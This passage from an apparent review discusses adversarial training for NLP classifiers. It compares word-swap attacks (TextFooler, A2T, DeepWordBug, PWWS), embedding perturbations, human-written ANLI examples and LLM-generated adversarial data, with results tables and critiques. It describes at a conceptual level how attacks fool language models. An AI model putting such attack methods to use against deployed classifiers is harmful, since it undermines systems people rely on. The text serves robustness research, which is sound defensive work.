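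Nie and colleagues also compared equal amounts of verified and unverified training examples. Training on verified model errors gave far higher accuracy, and with unverified examples from the later rounds, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. ANLI's development and test items are all verified errors, so testing on them favours training examples selected in the same way. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the success of the mixed set in question answering. Kaushik and colleagues saw the disadvantage of training only on verified errors mainly when they tested on other data.

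### Training against an automated attack

The simplest way to train against an attack is to run it once on the training data and retrain on the original and altered texts together. When Jin and colleagues tried this with TextFooler, the retrained models kept more of their accuracy under attack, and the attack had to change more words. But a retrained model may have new weak points that the altered texts don't cover.

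Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, therefore generated new examples throughout training. For a text x with label y, training minimises

L(x, y) + α · L(A(x), y)

Here L is the model's loss and A(x) is the version of x that an attack produces against the current model. α controls how much the altered text counts, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1. The altered text keeps the label y, so an invalid swap teaches the model a wrong answer.

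The training procedure starts with one ordinary pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, the attack alters training texts until the number that fool the model reaches 20% of the dataset's size. The model then trains on the original and altered texts.

The main obstacle to training on automated attacks is the time needed to generate them. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, so attacking 4,000 reviews, or 20% of the training set, would take about 19 hours before every pass through the data. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, took 5,988 seconds per 1,000 reviews, or less than seven hours for 4,000. It ranks words by the size of the loss gradient instead of deleting each one in turn, and it uses a smaller network to check similarity.

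Another approach avoids choosing words altogether. It slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word inside the model, in whichever direction hurts the model most. If e is the text in numerical form, δ the shift and ε its greatest permitted size, training looks for the settings θ of the network that achieve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e + δ, y) ]

HotFlip's first-order estimate of the rise in loss from a shift δ is ∇J · δ, which is greatest when δ points the same way as the gradient. With the gradient (2, −1) from the earlier example and an ε of 0.1, the worst shift is about (0.09, −0.04), and the loss rises by about 0.22. The estimate is more reliable here than for a word swap because the shift is small.

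The shifted numbers usually match no real word, so nobody could read the result or check its label. The method relies on the assumption that a small enough shift preserves the meaning. A model that resists small shifts may still fail when a word is replaced with a synonym whose numbers are much further away. *InfoBERT* (2020) nevertheless reports that adversarial training during fine-tuning improved both generalisation and robustness.

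### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether training against word swaps harms a model's ordinary performance. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), training against the attack gradually lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's standard accuracy on IMDB. The paper relates this to earlier work on images, which also found a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

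Yoo and Qi found that the effect of training on accuracy depends on where the substitute words come from. Training with A2T, which looks up synonyms, could improve standard accuracy, accuracy on texts from other sources, or both. A variant that takes its substitutes from BERT tended to lower both. They point out that BERT's substitutes fit the sentence but often fail to preserve its meaning. If the variant reverses the meaning as often as BAE seems to, many of its training examples have the wrong label.

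The number of adversarial examples may matter too. Yoo and Qi often got better results with fewer, so they generated only enough to equal a fifth of the dataset.

### Attacks the model has not seen

A defence that works only against the attack used in training has limited value, because a real attacker can choose another. Yoo and Qi found that training with A2T cut that attack's success rate by up to 70%. Training with either A2T or its variant that uses BERT's suggestions also lowered the other's success rate. Other word-swapping attacks became less effective too.

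On 1,000 altered texts that had fooled ordinary BERT models, BERT models trained with A2T were over 70% accurate on IMDB and Yelp. The ordinary models scored 0%, but the texts had been chosen because they fooled those models. Even another network with no adversarial training would get some of them right, because many altered texts that fool one model don't fool another. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit of A2T, and the results from re-running the attacks are better evidence.

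*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) tested training a classifier on several attacks at once. The six attacks included some that change words, some that change letters and one that does both. Each experiment held out one attack and trained the classifier on the others. Training on several attacks could protect better against the held-out attack than training on only one, presumably because the held-out attack had something in common with the others.

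How much the attacks have in common also matters in Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained DistilBERT either against TextFooler or against DeepWordBug, which changes letters and might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". DeepWordBug is nearly five times as fast, so it would be convenient if its clumsy examples also protected against synonym swaps. They then attacked each model with TextFooler and with PWWS, a synonym attack that neither kind of training had used:

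| Dataset | Trained against | Ordinary texts | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Nothing | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Nothing | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
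| AG News | Nothing | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under PWWS by 13 to 27 points, so protection carried over from one synonym attack to another. Training on DeepWordBug's examples raised it by 7 to 10 points, and extending that training from five passes to 20 didn't close the gap.

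Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's last layer, which represents each text as a list of numbers. DeepWordBug and TextFooler moved texts in much the same direction there, which may be why training on DeepWordBug's examples helped at all. But those examples clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's covered a wider area.

All of these models remained vulnerable, with an accuracy of only 18% to 43% under TextFooler even after training against it. The training also lowered their scores on ordinary film reviews and tweets by about three points, an effect that Dyrmishi and colleagues call negligible. Their description of TextFooler as "realistic" is also generous, since many of its word swaps failed the standards that Morris and colleagues set for meaning and grammar.

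### From word swaps to human adversaries

Training a model against one synonym attack can help protect it against another. Protecting it against adversarial text that people write freely is harder, and there have been few experiments on this.

*InfoBERT* covers both threats, but it tests a training method rather than whether training on one kind of example helps with the other. The method uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to encourage more stable representations of text. The researchers tested the models on ANLI, with and without ANLI in the training data, and on SNLI and MNLI items altered by TextFooler. Plain BERT scored 0.0% on the altered items, and RoBERTa fell from 90% to around 20%. The paper reports that *InfoBERT* was more robust to both kinds of example. The models in the TextFooler test had trained only on ordinary SNLI and MNLI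 data, so the result isn't evidence that human-written examples protect against word swaps.

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite direction in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They took a BERT model trained on SNLI, MNLI and round 1 of ANLI and trained it further on generated examples. TextFooler and BERT-Attack produced some of these by altering round 1's hypotheses. The researchers' own methods, DI and ICE, produced others by learning to imitate the human writers.

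DI and ICE both use T5, a language model about as good at NLI as the BERT model it was meant to improve. DI gives T5 a passage and a label and trains it to write a hypothesis like those from the round 1 writers. ICE adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. ICE often recombines phrases from existing examples. For instance, from items about the population of Nassau County and the Crystal Mountain Resort, it produced the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

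| Training of BERT | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI and ANLI round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 82% | 77% |
| then TextFooler examples | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 13% | 7% |
| then BERT-Attack examples | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% | not given | not given |
| then DI examples | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 74% | 69% |
| then ICE examples | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 75% | 66% |

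Training on the word swaps did not clearly improve accuracy on the human-written items, and it lowered accuracy considerably on round 1. Training on the imitations raised accuracy on the two later rounds by about 7 to 11 points, even though the generators that produced them had been trained only on round 1.

However, the TextFooler model also scored 7% on MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. A model can do that badly only if it systematically avoids the right answer, possibly because the last stage of training used only generated examples. TextFooler keeps the texts that the model gets "wrong", so training only on these may teach the model to reverse its judgement. Sinha and colleagues also checked 100 TextFooler examples and found that only 51 still had the correct label. Other studies found that TextFooler training on reviews, tweets and news caused little or no loss of ordinary accuracy.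 The MNLI result is therefore weak evidence that training on word swaps is harmful in general, though it shows that it can badly damage accuracy in NLI.

The imitation methods also lowered accuracy on MNLI by another 8 to 11 points. The order of training may be part of the problem. BERT had already lost nine points on MNLI when Sinha and colleagues trained it on round 1 after the ordinary data. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model trained on SNLI, MNLI and round 1 together scored almost the same on ANLI as the model trained in sequence, and still got 86.3% on MNLI.

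The share of correct labels poorly predicted which method would help. Only 39% of the DI examples that the researchers checked had the right label, a smaller share than for TextFooler, yet DI improved the model on all three rounds. But it needed a great many examples. Accuracy on round 1 was 41.8% with 10,000 DI examples, lower than with none, and peaked at 48.2% with 850,000.

Word swaps did somewhat better on hate speech detection. Training on TextFooler's examples raised the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a hateful text above a harmless one) from 0.76 to 0.78 on the round the examples came from, but not on later rounds. Half of the hate speech dataset consists of small edits that people made to existing texts, and these edits resemble word swaps more than ANLI's hypotheses do.

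Sinha and colleagues used only stored examples and didn't ask anyone to attack the improved models. New writers might have adapted and fooled those models just as often.

### Language models as writers and checkers

*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead of people to write adversarial examples and check their labels. For each SNLI premise, the system finds similar examples with each of the three labels and shows them to Llama 4 Scout, a large language model, which writes a new hypothesis for a target label. The system discards the hypothesis if the target model classifies it correctly. Three other language models then label each remaining pair, and the system adds the pair to the training data only if all three choose the target label. It then retrains the target model and repeats the cycle.

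The target was the smaller version of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI. Kazoom and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from 88.48% to 92.60% on SNLI, from 54.67% to 71.99% on MNLI, and from 75.04% to 80.95% on ANLI.

The ANLI figures are hard to believe. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a larger RoBERTa model with more training data scored 31.1% on ANLI, and every model did far better on MNLI than on ANLI. Here a weaker model starts 20 points higher on ANLI than on MNLI. Unless an error in the data or labels explains this, the two tests can't have been the same kind, so the reported gain is weak evidence of protection against human adversaries.

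The SNLI results don't have this problem, though some of the gain may come from further training on original SNLI items, which the system mixed in. With one language model judging the labels, 16,147 generated examples passed and the retrained target scored 91.02%. Requiring all three judges to agree left only 6,438 examples but raised the score to 92.13%.
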